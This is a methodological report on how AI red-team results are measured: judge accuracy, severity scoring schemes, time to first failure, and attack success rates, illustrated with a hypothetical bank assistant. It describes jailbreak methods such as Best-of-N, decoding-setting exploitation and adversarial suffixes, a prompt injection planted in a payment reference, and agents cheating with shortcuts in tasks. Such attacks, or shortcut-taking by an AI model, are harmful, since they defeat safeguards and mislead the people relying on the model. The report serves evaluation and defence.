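Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attempts that really succeeded which the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of attempts that really failed which it also counts as successes. For tests with one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula:

expected measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

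In their example, attacks on two systems have the same true success rate of 0.5, and the same judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The table shows the results this would produce over 1,000 attempts on each system, using the error rates that those figures imply.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that really succeeded | 500 | 500 |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
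| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Real successes the judge counts | 380 | 450 |
| Failed attempts it counts as successes | 80 | 150 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |
| Wrong verdicts | 200 | 200 |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each system, but on A it mostly misses successful attacks, while on B it mostly raises false alarms. A buyer would conclude that A is safer, although the two systems are equally vulnerable.

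False positives inflate the reported success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts on the bank's assistant succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. It labels 90 of the real successes and 990 of the failed attempts as successes, so the testers report a success rate of 10.8% when the true rate is 1%. A false positive can also make the measured time to first failure too short.

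Testers who know both error rates can reverse the formula to get the true rate, which is the measured rate minus the FPR, divided by the TPR minus the FPR. For system B, that is 0.30 divided by 0.60, or 0.5. But they need the error rates for that particular system, because a judge may be less accurate on one system's replies than on another's. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

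A judge's accuracy can also depend on the kind of attack. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a request, which may make the target produce confused text that a judge mistakes for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack method.

### How well model judges agree with people

Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. If two reviewers each flag 10% of replies at random, they will agree on about 82% of all replies, but kappa will be about 0.

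Model judges can agree closely with people on clear cases. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) asked three people to label 100 responses as harmful or harmless. GPT-4 matched the majority on 96 of them, for a kappa of 0.92. The three people were almost unanimous, which suggests the sample contained few borderline responses.

People agree less often when they have to apply a detailed rule. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether models' replies broke particular rules. They agreed with each other 88.9% of the time and with the model judge almost as often, 86.7% of the time. The judge and a reviewer still disagreed on roughly one reply in eight.

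The choice of judge can greatly affect how accurately failures are identified. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three models as judges on 279 conversations in which an automated attacker had tried to get a target to break a policy. It scored them by F1, which falls when a judge misses violations or flags harmless conversations. GPT-OSS-20B scored 86%, GPT-4o-mini 66% and Qwen-3-8B 62%. The two human reviewers' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.73 before they settled their disagreements by discussion.

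A judge's reliability also depends on the subject. *Say It Differently* (2025) compared two model judges, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-72B, with two expert reviewers and found both models reliable on explicitly harmful content. Qwen2.5 came slightly closer to the experts overall, particularly on persuasive misinformation. At the bank, a judge might recognise instructions for card fraud but miss a reply that makes a risky investment sound safe.

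*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic results. It used five attack methods on four open-weight models, which anyone can download. People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four judge models were only slightly more accurate than chance. One judge's accuracy on replies to unmodified harmful requests was 45% for one target model and 58% for another.

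Those figures cover only the replies that people rated, all of which another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This selection excluded most plain refusals, which are usually easy to judge, so the figures do not describe a judge's accuracy over a whole assessment. The four judges also all date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

The study is more informative about what happens after a tool has flagged a reply. By its own counts, people considered 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of them. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also reports that the number of replies fell as the ratings rose, which fits the counts.)

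Some attacks benefit more than others from a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and keeps the reply that a judge rates as most harmful. Each extra reply is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

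Adding more judges may not solve the problem, because they can make the same mistakes. On some kinds of request, the four judges in the study were nearly unanimous but often wrong. *BAITBENCH* (2026) found something similar when it tested whether AI agents cheat by taking shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Two judges agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human verdict on only 19 of 25 cases. Those 25 were mostly difficult cases, so the judges probably did better on the rest.

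The bank can check its own judge by having compliance staff label a random sample of its assistant's replies, including both those the judge flagged and those it passed. Staff who look only at flagged replies will find false alarms but none of the leaks the judge missed.

### How CVSS rates a conventional flaw

Once the testers have confirmed a failure, they rate its severity. Security teams often rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the non-profit FIRST maintains. Scores run from 0 to 10. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium and anything lower is low.

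The base score depends on the access an attacker needs and the damage the attack does. The assessor records whether the attack works over the internet, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker must have and whether a victim has to do anything. According to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*, the assessor also rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack affects.

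Two OWASP examples show the range of scores. A malicious software library that takes over the computer running an AI agent scores 9.3 because the attacker needs no login, the victim does nothing unusual, and all three kinds of damage to the computer are rated high. A defect that leaves gaps in an agent's logs scores 5.3 because the attacker needs an ordinary account and the only damage is a low loss of integrity.

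Rapid7 (2023) warns that the base score measures a flaw's severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Optional metrics cover current threats and an organisation's particular circumstances. The US National Vulnerability Database does not assess these metrics, according to NIST, so the bank would have to do so itself.

### Failures that CVSS fits badly

NCC Group's *Non-deterministic nature of prompt injection* points out that prompt injection is harder to confirm than SQL injection because a language model's output is partly random. Suppose an injected instruction makes the bank's assistant send money once in 50 tries. The CVSS base score has no metric for that success rate, so one assessor might rate the attack's complexity as low because anyone can type the message, while another might rate it as high because the attacker has to keep trying.

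A CVSS base score may also fail to reflect a repair. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a filter that stopped one reported jailbreak technique in more than 99% of cases, but argues that no such filter can eliminate the risk. If a filter reduced the bank's one success in 50 to one in 5,000, the assistant would be much safer, but its CVSS base score could stay the same because the attack would still be possible and would cause the same damage.

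CVSS is also poorly suited to scoring harmful text. A racist sentence from the bank's assistant discloses no data, changes no records and interrupts no service. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, argues that CVSS still suits many AI security findings but safety findings need scoring specific to each customer.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three other established methods to 56 attacks on language models. The scores barely varied between types of attack, so they would help little in deciding what to repair first. However, three language models produced the ratings, and human assessors might have distinguished the attacks more sharply.

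### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS to AI agents. Version 0.8 is dated 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS is based on the premise that a flaw becomes more dangerous when the software around it can act independently.

The assessor starts with the CVSS base score, then rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. These include whether it acts without human approval, what tools it can use, whether it remembers earlier sessions and whether it can modify itself. The total determines how much of the gap between the base score and 10 the formula fills:

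AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × feature total ÷ 10 × threat multiplier) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is 2.1, but the features, which total 6.5, and a threat multiplier of 0.97 together bring the score to 7.1, moving the flaw from low to high severity. OWASP advises restricting the agent in such cases, for example by reducing its autonomy or shortening its memory, because a patch alone would leave most of the risk in place. Across OWASP's ten examples, three flaws are critical under CVSS and seven under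 AIVSS.

The mitigation factor can have an even larger effect. With strong defences, the highest possible score is 6.7, so no flaw can be rated high or critical. With partial defences, the maximum is 8.3. OWASP tells assessors to assume weak defences unless they can show otherwise, and describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong defences as provisional. Two assessors who disagree only about the quality of the bank's guardrails could report very different numbers of critical flaws.

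### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft announced a severity scheme for flaws in its own AI products in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The scheme rates each flaw by the type of attack and its result, without calculating a score. A prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops to "important".

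If the injection only changes what the model writes, Microsoft treats it as a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its principles for responsible AI. Extracting the system prompt is "not in scope", whatever the prompt contains. Microsoft describes the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit.

Harmful text can still count as a critical failure under the scheme. If an attacker corrupts a model's training data, for example, the flaw is critical when the model's output goes directly to other users, but low-severity when only the attacker sees it.

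Assessors can still disagree about which category applies. Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection to obtain a confidential message that another customer typed to the bank's assistant. If assessors classify this as prompt injection, they could rate it critical if the customer did nothing to trigger it. If they classify it as "input extraction", which covers other users' inputs, they would rate it important.

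### Four failures and four counts

Suppose testers find four failures in the bank's assistant. It writes a sentence that disparages customers from one ethnic group, writes a poem about football, reveals its system prompt, and sends £500 to an attacker who planted an instruction in a payment reference. The table gives their ratings under CVSS, AIVSS, Microsoft's scheme, and a broad scale the bank might write for itself, on which anything that could embarrass the bank in the press is critical.

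| Failure | CVSS | AIVSS | Microsoft | Broad in-house scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased sentence | 2.1, low | 5.9, medium | Content-related issue | Critical |
| Off-topic poem | 0, none | 4.9, medium | Content-related issue | Critical |
| System prompt disclosed | 5.3, medium | 7.6, high | Not in scope | Critical |
| Transfer on an attacker's instruction | 8.7, high | 9.3, critical | Critical | Critical |
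| **Number of critical failures** | **0** | **1** | **1** | **4** |

The CVSS scores are approximate. Three come from comparable OWASP examples: the biased sentence takes the score for inaccurate answers, the system prompt takes the score for gaps in the logs, and the transfer takes the score for an agent that misuses leftover administrator credentials. The poem scores 0 because it does none of the damage that CVSS measures. The AIVSS scores assume a feature total of 5, a demonstrated attack and weak defences.

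AIVSS is meant for security flaws in agents, and applying it more widely can inflate scores. The formula gives the poem 4.9 points for features such as the assistant's ability to make payments, which had nothing to do with the poem. An assessor who counted only the relevant features would score the poem lower.

Even the transfer is not critical under every reasonable reading. If the bank had partial defences, the transfer's AIVSS score would fall to 7.7, which is below critical. Under Microsoft's scheme, it would be rated important rather than critical if the customer had to press "confirm" before the money left the account. Either change would reduce the number of critical failures from one to zero.

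### Broad and narrow definitions of "critical"

A bank could reasonably want a broad scale that includes harmful text. It can refund a fraudulent £500 transfer within a day, but a screenshot of its assistant insulting an ethnic group could drive customers away for years and attract a regulator's attention. Air Canada lost a legal case over its chatbot's words alone. If managers use severity ratings to judge which failures would hurt the company most, a scale that ignores text will sometimes mislead them.

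A broad scale makes it harder to decide what to fix first. If the testers report 40 critical failures and 39 are poems, the engineers may take weeks to reach the payment flaw. The harm from a poem is also a matter of opinion, since most customers would never see it and some who did would be amused.

Critical ratings on a narrow scale are also easier to verify. Testers can confirm a transfer by checking the ledger, so they don't need a model judge to rate it critical. On a broad scale, many critical ratings depend on a model judge's reading of a few sentences, and the judge's false positives are counted as critical failures. This may have happened in Zscaler's report, which doesn't define "critical".

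The bank could follow Microsoft and rate security flaws and harmful content separately. The biased sentence would then go to the compliance team as urgent while the engineers work on the transfer. But a single count of critical failures would either leave out one kind of harm or combine two that the bank rates separately.

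## Measuring time to first failure

The severity scale also determines when the testers stop timing. Of the bank's four failures, the poem about football would have ended the test under the broad in-house scale, but none of the four would have ended it under CVSS.

### Start, stop and clock

The time to first failure depends on when the clock starts. If it starts at the first prompt, testers who spend two days beforehand reading the assistant's documentation will usually report a shorter time than testers who learn by attacking.

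The end point of the measurement is just as variable. An attempt succeeds, the judge flags it later, and a person may confirm it the next day. If a tool sends its attacks overnight and judges the replies in the morning, the testers have to take the time of the successful attempt from the message log.

Red teams also have to choose whether to measure elapsed time, hours of testers' work, attempts or money. Suppose a tester sends one bank's assistant a message a minute and gets a critical failure after three hours. An automated tool sends another bank's assistant 100 messages a minute and gets one after 16 minutes. The second assistant failed in about one-eleventh of the time, but only after almost nine times as many attempts (1,600 compared with 180). If the tester costs £60 an hour and each automated message costs 2p, the manual test costs £180 and the automated one £32.

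### From a failure rate to a time

If each attempt has the same chance p of causing a failure, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt does not break the system, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that none of n attempts do. With p at 1%, the chance of at least one failure passes 50% at the 69th attempt. On the same system, the median time to first failure would therefore be about 7 minutes for a tool that makes ten attempts a minute and 69 minutes for a person who makes one a minute.

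The result of a single test can be far from the median. With p still at 1%, one test in ten would produce a failure within about 11 attempts, and one in ten would produce none in the first 229. Two equally skilled testers could therefore report times for the same assistant that differ by a factor of 20. The bank would have to repeat the test several times, starting fresh each time, to learn much about its assistant's typical time to first failure.

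A narrower definition of failure lengthens the time to first failure in proportion. If only one attempt in 1,000 causes a failure that the tester rates critical, the median rises from 69 attempts to 693.

The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a flawless system will still be recorded as failing after a median of 69 attempts.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 1% of assistants have a missing permission check that any request for another customer's balance will expose, and the other 99% have no such flaw. A tester who makes these requests will find a failure in 1% of assistants, whether they make one attempt on each or 1,000. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 1,000 attempts on each would break nearly every assistant. An attacking program that learns from its earlier attempts has a rising chance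 of success, so it departs from the formula in the other direction.

Averaging over easy and hard targets can also mislead. Mulla and colleagues found an overall success rate of 1.97% per message across Dreadnode's hacking puzzles. If every puzzle had that rate, the median number of messages to first success would be 35. But the rates for individual puzzles ranged from 28.14% down to 0.03%, which would imply medians of 3 and about 2,300 messages. At one message a minute, those would take 3 minutes and about a day and a half.

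### How many attempts fit into 16 minutes

Zscaler does not say how many attempts its tool made in the 16 minutes. The calculations here and in the next two subsections apply textbook formulas to Zscaler's published figures and are not Zscaler's own.

The table shows what chance of failure per attempt would produce a 16-minute median at three speeds, if all the systems were equally weak.

| Attempts per minute | Attempts in 16 minutes | Chance of a critical failure per attempt |
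|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 160 | 0.43% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 0.043% |

The same 16 minutes could therefore mean that a system fails once in 24 attempts or once in about 2,300. The slowest speed, one attempt a minute, is unlikely. Zscaler made 222,000 attacks in at least 25 enterprise environments, an average of at most about 8,900 in each. That many attacks would take six days without a break at one a minute, but an hour and a half at 100 a minute.

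The number of attacks also makes it less surprising that every system failed. Even if each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, 8,900 independent attempts would produce at least one failure in one environment 99.99% of the time, and in all 25 environments more than 99% of the time. The finding is stronger if Zscaler's 95 "pairs" were separate systems, because each would then have faced only about 2,300 attempts. At 0.1% per attempt, about nine of the 95 would have survived. Still, a chance of only about 0.2% per attempt would give even odds that all 95 failed.

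False alarms could also produce the 16-minute figure. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the upper limit in Zscaler's brochure, a flawless system would get its first false alarm after a median of 139 attempts. A tool making about nine attempts a minute would reach that point in 16 minutes, although the alarm would count only if the tool also rated it critical. Nothing Zscaler has published shows that this happened, but its figures do not rule it out.

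### The gap between 16 and 87 minutes

Zscaler also reports that 90% of systems had failed within 87 minutes, which is 5.4 times the median. If every system had the same constant chance of failing in any minute, 90% would have failed within 3.3 times the median, or 53 minutes. Systems that survived the first quarter of an hour therefore failed more slowly than they would have at a constant rate.

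Engineers often describe such data with a Weibull curve, in which the share of systems that have not yet failed at time t is

exp(−(t/b)^k)

The parameter b sets the time scale, and the shape parameter k describes how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant when k = 1, rises when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. The curve through both of Zscaler's points has a b of about 27 minutes and a k of about 0.7, so its failure rate falls over time.

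The group's failure rate can fall over time even if no assistant becomes harder to break during its test. Suppose half of the systems are weak, with a median time to failure of 8 minutes, half are stronger, with a median of 37 minutes, and each system's failure rate stays constant. About 50% of the group will have failed after 16 minutes and 90% after 87 minutes, which matches both of Zscaler's figures. The group's rate falls because the weak systems tend to fail first. By the 16th minute, three-quarters of the remaining systems are strong ones.

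The difference in times could arise even if the systems' defences were equally strong. The same difference would appear if every assistant failed once in 400 attempts on average but half of them accepted nearly five times as many messages a minute as the others. The tool may also have run its most effective probes first.

Two points are not enough to distinguish these explanations, because a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit almost any two points. The full list of failure times would help, though perhaps not much. The Weibull curve predicts that 9% of systems fail in the first minute and the mixture predicts 5%, a difference of one failure among 25 systems.

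The fall in the rate is weak evidence against the possibility that the recorded failures were random false alarms on flawless systems. If all the systems were tested at the same speed, such false alarms would arrive at a constant rate, and 90% of systems would have had one by about 53 minutes.

The fastest failure, at one second, adds little information. The shortest time tends to fall as more systems are tested, even if the systems are no weaker. If systems failed at a constant rate with a median time to failure of 16 minutes, the fastest of 25 would fail after 55 seconds on average, and the fastest of 95 after 15 seconds. A single lucky first message is enough to produce a one-second minimum.

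The median itself is uncertain with so few systems. If Zscaler tested 25 and their times followed the Weibull curve, the 95% confidence interval for the median would run from about 7 to 34 minutes. A rival firm could therefore report a median of 30 minutes for its own customers' assistants without showing that they are safer.

### What a failure in every system implies

Even if all 25 systems tested fail, some untested systems might not. If 89% of all systems would fail, the chance that 25 chosen at random would all fail is 0.89^25, or about 5%. This makes 89% the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the true share. If 95 of 95 fail, the bound rises to 97%.

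Zscaler does not say how it chose the systems, so neither bound applies to enterprises in general. If the systems were a random sample of enterprise AI, even the lower bound would be alarming. The calculation also assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. It estimates the share of similar systems that would have at least one reported critical failure in a scan of the same length, with the same tool and severity scale.

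### Systems that had not failed when testing stopped

Zscaler reports that every system failed, but most testers will stop before every system has failed. If a system has not failed when testing stops after two hours, its time to first failure is censored, which means the test shows only that the time is longer than two hours.

The Kaplan-Meier curve is the usual way to include censored times. At each failure, the analyst calculates the share of systems still under test that survived that moment and multiplies it by the previous survival estimate. A system whose test ended without a failure is included up to that point and left out afterwards.

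Suppose a bank tests five assistants. Three fail, after 5, 16 and 40 minutes. The testers run out of time on the other two, one after 30 minutes and the other after two hours.

| Minute | Event | Systems under test just before | Calculation | Estimated share not yet failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A fails | 5 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 16 | B fails | 4 | 80% × 3/4 | 60% |
| 30 | Testing of C stops | 3 | No change | 60% |
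| 40 | D fails | 2 | 60% × 1/2 | 30% |
| 120 | Testing of E stops | 1 | No change | 30% |

The estimated share first falls below half at 40 minutes, so that is the median. Leaving out C and E because they never failed would give a median of 16 minutes, based on the remaining times of 5, 16 and 40. Treating the end of each test as a failure would give 30 minutes. With only five systems, all these estimates are rough, but leaving out the survivors always makes the systems look weaker than they were.

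The method assumes that the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close the system was to failing. That holds if testing of C stopped after half an hour because the testers' booking ended. If it stopped because C's guardrails locked the testers out, C was probably stronger than the systems that stayed in the test, and the true median could be longer than 40 minutes.

Censoring may also affect Zscaler's 16-minute median. If the "first test" was a whole scan, the times are censored for the 28% of enterprises whose first scan was clean. If Zscaler replaced those times with times from later scans, the median is too short.

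### Failure times within a conversation

Security researchers estimated the time needed to compromise conventional computer systems long before companies had AI assistants to test. More recently, *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censored times, to conversations with nine language models.

Each conversation began with an academic question that the model answered correctly. Up to eight follow-up messages then pressed the model to change its answer. Time to failure was the number of these turns up to the first wrong answer, so the event was an error on a subject such as law or medicine, not a security failure. If the model was still right after the eighth turn, the time was censored.

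Li and colleagues describe the risk by the hazard, h(t), which is the chance that the model fails at turn t if it has not failed before. The chance that it survives t turns is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the hazard is 10% on the first turn, 20% on the second and 30% on the third, the model's chance of surviving all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. When the hazard is the same p on every turn, the chance of surviving t turns is (1 − p)^t, the expression for independent attempts. The Kaplan-Meier curve is also this product, with each hazard estimated as the share of the remaining systems that failed on that turn.

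In the test data for one part of the study, 88 conversations failed and 52 were censored, meaning they ended without a failure. The failures came at turn 5.7 on average, which excludes the censored conversations. If all 52 had failed on a ninth turn, the average would have been 6.9.

Li and colleagues report that the risk accelerated as the conversation went on, whereas the rate in Zscaler's figures fell. Both can be right, because pressure can build up within one conversation, while in a scan of many systems the weak ones fail early and leave the stronger ones. A bank that tests its assistant only with single messages would learn nothing about how risk changes during a conversation.

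The study also found that sudden changes of subject or wording between messages greatly increased the hazard of failure, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. The total amount of change over the conversation seemed to protect the models, which Li and colleagues attribute to adaptation. A simpler explanation for at least part of that effect is that the total can only grow with each turn, so conversations that last longer have more time to reach a high total. Li and colleagues say the effect is not an artefact, because it also appeared in a second type of statistical model, but that model also used totals over the conversation.

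### Solve times of people and programs

Mulla and colleagues measure the time from a user's first message on a puzzle until the message that solves it, including every break in between. Someone who makes one attempt on Monday and solves the puzzle on Thursday has a time of three days.

Among users who succeeded, the median time was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. By these figures, working by hand was 7.7 times faster, although the paper gives 5.2. It also reports a median of 22.07 minutes for users who solved puzzles and 42.31 minutes for unsolved attempts. The 22.07-minute median cannot come from the same set of times as the first two, because a group's median cannot be higher than the medians of both its parts. The paper must have counted either the times or the users differently.

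Including breaks in solve times has a large effect on averages. On one puzzle, the median solve time was 3.9 minutes by hand and 25.8 minutes with automation, while the average was 321.4 hours by hand and 0.6 hours with automation. People were almost seven times faster than automation by the median but about 500 times slower by the average. Most people who solved the puzzle by hand did so quickly, but some must have come back to it weeks later, and their times greatly raise the average.

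These times also cover only successful users, and 41.1% of users never solved a puzzle. A user who gave up after 40 minutes has a censored time, like assistant C in the bank's test. A Kaplan-Meier curve would include those users, but it would still overestimate their chances of solving a puzzle, since people often give up because they are stuck.

Mulla and colleagues also warn that automated solutions are biased toward harder puzzles, because someone who can solve a puzzle by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program for it. The medians of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes therefore do not show that a person would beat a program at the same task.

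Comparing times on a single puzzle removes some of that bias but leaves few cases to compare. On several puzzles, only one or two users succeeded with automation. On another, the paper gives median times of 82 minutes with automation and 167 minutes by hand, but its table lists no manual solutions to that puzzle.

The result also depends on whether the test measures minutes or attempts. On puzzles that called for a systematic search, automation had the higher success rate, but the people who succeeded by hand had a median time 13 minutes shorter. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 messages and manual ones 8. Part of that gap exists because the researchers partly used the number of messages to decide which sessions were automated. The gap would still matter to a bank that pays for each message, or to one whose live system locks an account after 20 blocked messages.

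### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how much work its experts need to get past the safeguards that AI developers build into their models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives this as the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests.

The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in one leading model, and more than 7 hours in another released six months later. The UK government called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

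That ratio rests on one search for each model. If search times varied as much as they do under a constant rate of discovery, two equally well-defended models would differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time. The better evidence of a difference is that the experts had to develop a new attack for the second model, while they could use an already public weakness on the first. The 10 minutes therefore exclude the work of discovering that weakness.

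The institute found much less progress outside biological misuse, and some recent systems were still open to basic, widely available attacks. It does not claim that safeguards improved 40-fold in general. According to a summary of a talk by the leader of its red team, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), breaking safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A developer could therefore report minutes or hours depending on which requests the testers chose.

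These times measure how long the institute's experts took to find an attack that worked reliably and produced answers nearly as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards, not how long they took to cause a first failure. They must have got their first forbidden answer earlier. The institute notes that some models answered certain harmful requests with no jailbreak at all, and those models might have failed within seconds under a measure like Zscaler's.

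The experts may also have had help that an outsider would lack. OpenAI says it gave the institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed and its internal policy guidance for tests of its biological safeguards. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for safety, and OpenAI switched off some defences so that they could test others separately. Such access should make attacks quicker to find. The trends report does not name the two models behind the 40-fold figure, so it is unclear whether that access affected either time. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the one that took them 7 hours.

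The most recent time comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026). Davies's team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. This result doesn't show that safeguards weakened slightly from the previous year's 7 hours, or improved greatly from the 10 minutes for harmful content outside biology, because the models and the requests were different. Six hours of elapsed time would also mean 30 hours of work if five people worked throughout.

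Expert hours become harder to interpret as machines do more of the searching. In another test described by The New York Times, the team's program sent a chatbot thousands of automated questions and prompts until its safeguards failed. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert might start such a program in ten minutes and leave it running for a week, so the time to first failure would be ten minutes if measured in expert time and seven days if measured in elapsed time.

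Testers can measure this kind of search in computing time. OpenAI reports that its automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a chip widely used for AI. This figure covers the whole search, so it does not show how soon the first jailbreak turned up.

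## Attack success rates and why they often cannot be compared

Many assessments report an attack success rate instead of a time. Two firms could test the bank's assistant and correctly report success rates of 5% and 80%, so these rates can be hard to compare, even though they look easier to compare than times, which depend on how the timing is defined.

### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to the results of clinical trials. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment, doctors use the percentages to estimate how future patients would do. If the researchers had followed the first group for only two years, the comparison would be invalid. Recruiting more patients would not fix it, because one percentage would estimate two-year survival and the other three-year survival.

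A success rate estimates the chance that a certain kind of attacker would achieve a certain kind of goal. Which chance it estimates depends on the tester's choice of threat model, goals, criterion for success and aggregation rule. One tester might estimate the chance that a customer can obtain a neighbour's balance with one message to the bank's assistant. Another might estimate the chance that someone who has read the system prompt can get the assistant to recommend a rival bank at least once in 50 messages.

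According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if the two underlying quantities are worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its own quantity. The second condition fails if many test prompts break no rule, or if the judge makes more mistakes on one system than on the other. In one example they cite, a rule-based judge gave a jailbreak a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which reversed the ranking.

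Results from two runs of the same test may not be comparable. If the bank's engineers train a guardrail on last year's attack messages, a lower success rate on those messages this year may show only that the guardrail has learned to block them. Tests that use different prompts can sometimes be compared. A Canadian bank would need different prompts for English and French, but it could compare the two rates if it used the same definition of failure and equally difficult goals in both languages.

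### A rate of 0.89 against a rate of 0.31

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways to jailbreak Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Their method, Generation Exploitation, sends the forbidden request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The older method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds a string of characters to the request and refines the string over 500 steps. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the older one, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

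For each request, Generation Exploitation collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the response that looked most like a success, and the judge evaluated that one. The older method generated one response per request, after the last of its 500 steps. The 0.89 therefore estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single response does.

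Counting this way can make a very weak attack look strong. If each of the 392 responses to a request had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 98% of the time. The request would nearly always count as a success, even though it would add almost nothing to a success rate based on single responses.

Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would test 392 of the 500 strings the older method produced and count a success if any of them worked. Huang and colleagues could reply that the older method's 500 refinement steps also take work, so one response from it should not count as one unit of effort. Comparing effort would require figures for the computing time each method used, which the two success rates do not include.

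### The same rate for one attempt and different rates for 49

Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether certain settings really made the model easier to break. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests at every setting. One setting was temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often when raised. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for single responses was about 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

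Both results are possible because different sets of success rates can average 20%. Suppose a tester has ten goals. At a low temperature, every attempt at two of them succeeds and every attempt at the other eight fails, so the rate is 20% whether the tester makes one attempt per goal or 49. At a high temperature, each attempt has a one in five chance of success, whatever the goal. The rate for single attempts is still 20%, but with 49 attempts per goal the tester will almost certainly achieve all ten. The pattern in the real model was less clear-cut. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one.

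The bank sets its assistant's temperature, and customers cannot change it in the chat window. If the bank tests each goal only once, it may see no difference between two temperatures, even though an attacker who keeps trying would succeed far more often at one of them.

The example also shows why converting a single-attempt rate into a repeated-attempt rate requires knowing how the successes are spread across goals. The chance of at least one success in n attempts depends on the single-attempt rate for each goal, which cannot be recovered from the average.

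### Plain requests repeated 50 times

Comparisons between jailbreaks and ordinary requests have the same problem. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, using 160 requests, some of which broke no policy. They counted a method as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked, but they tried each request only once without a jailbreak. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method had a success rate of 0.88, and most of the others stayed below 0.6. The rate without a jailbreak was 0.31, so most of the methods appeared to help.

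Chouldechova and colleagues tried each plain request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and the success rate rose to 0.83. With a similar number of attempts, the best of the 17 methods was therefore barely ahead of repeating the plain request, and most of the others were well behind.

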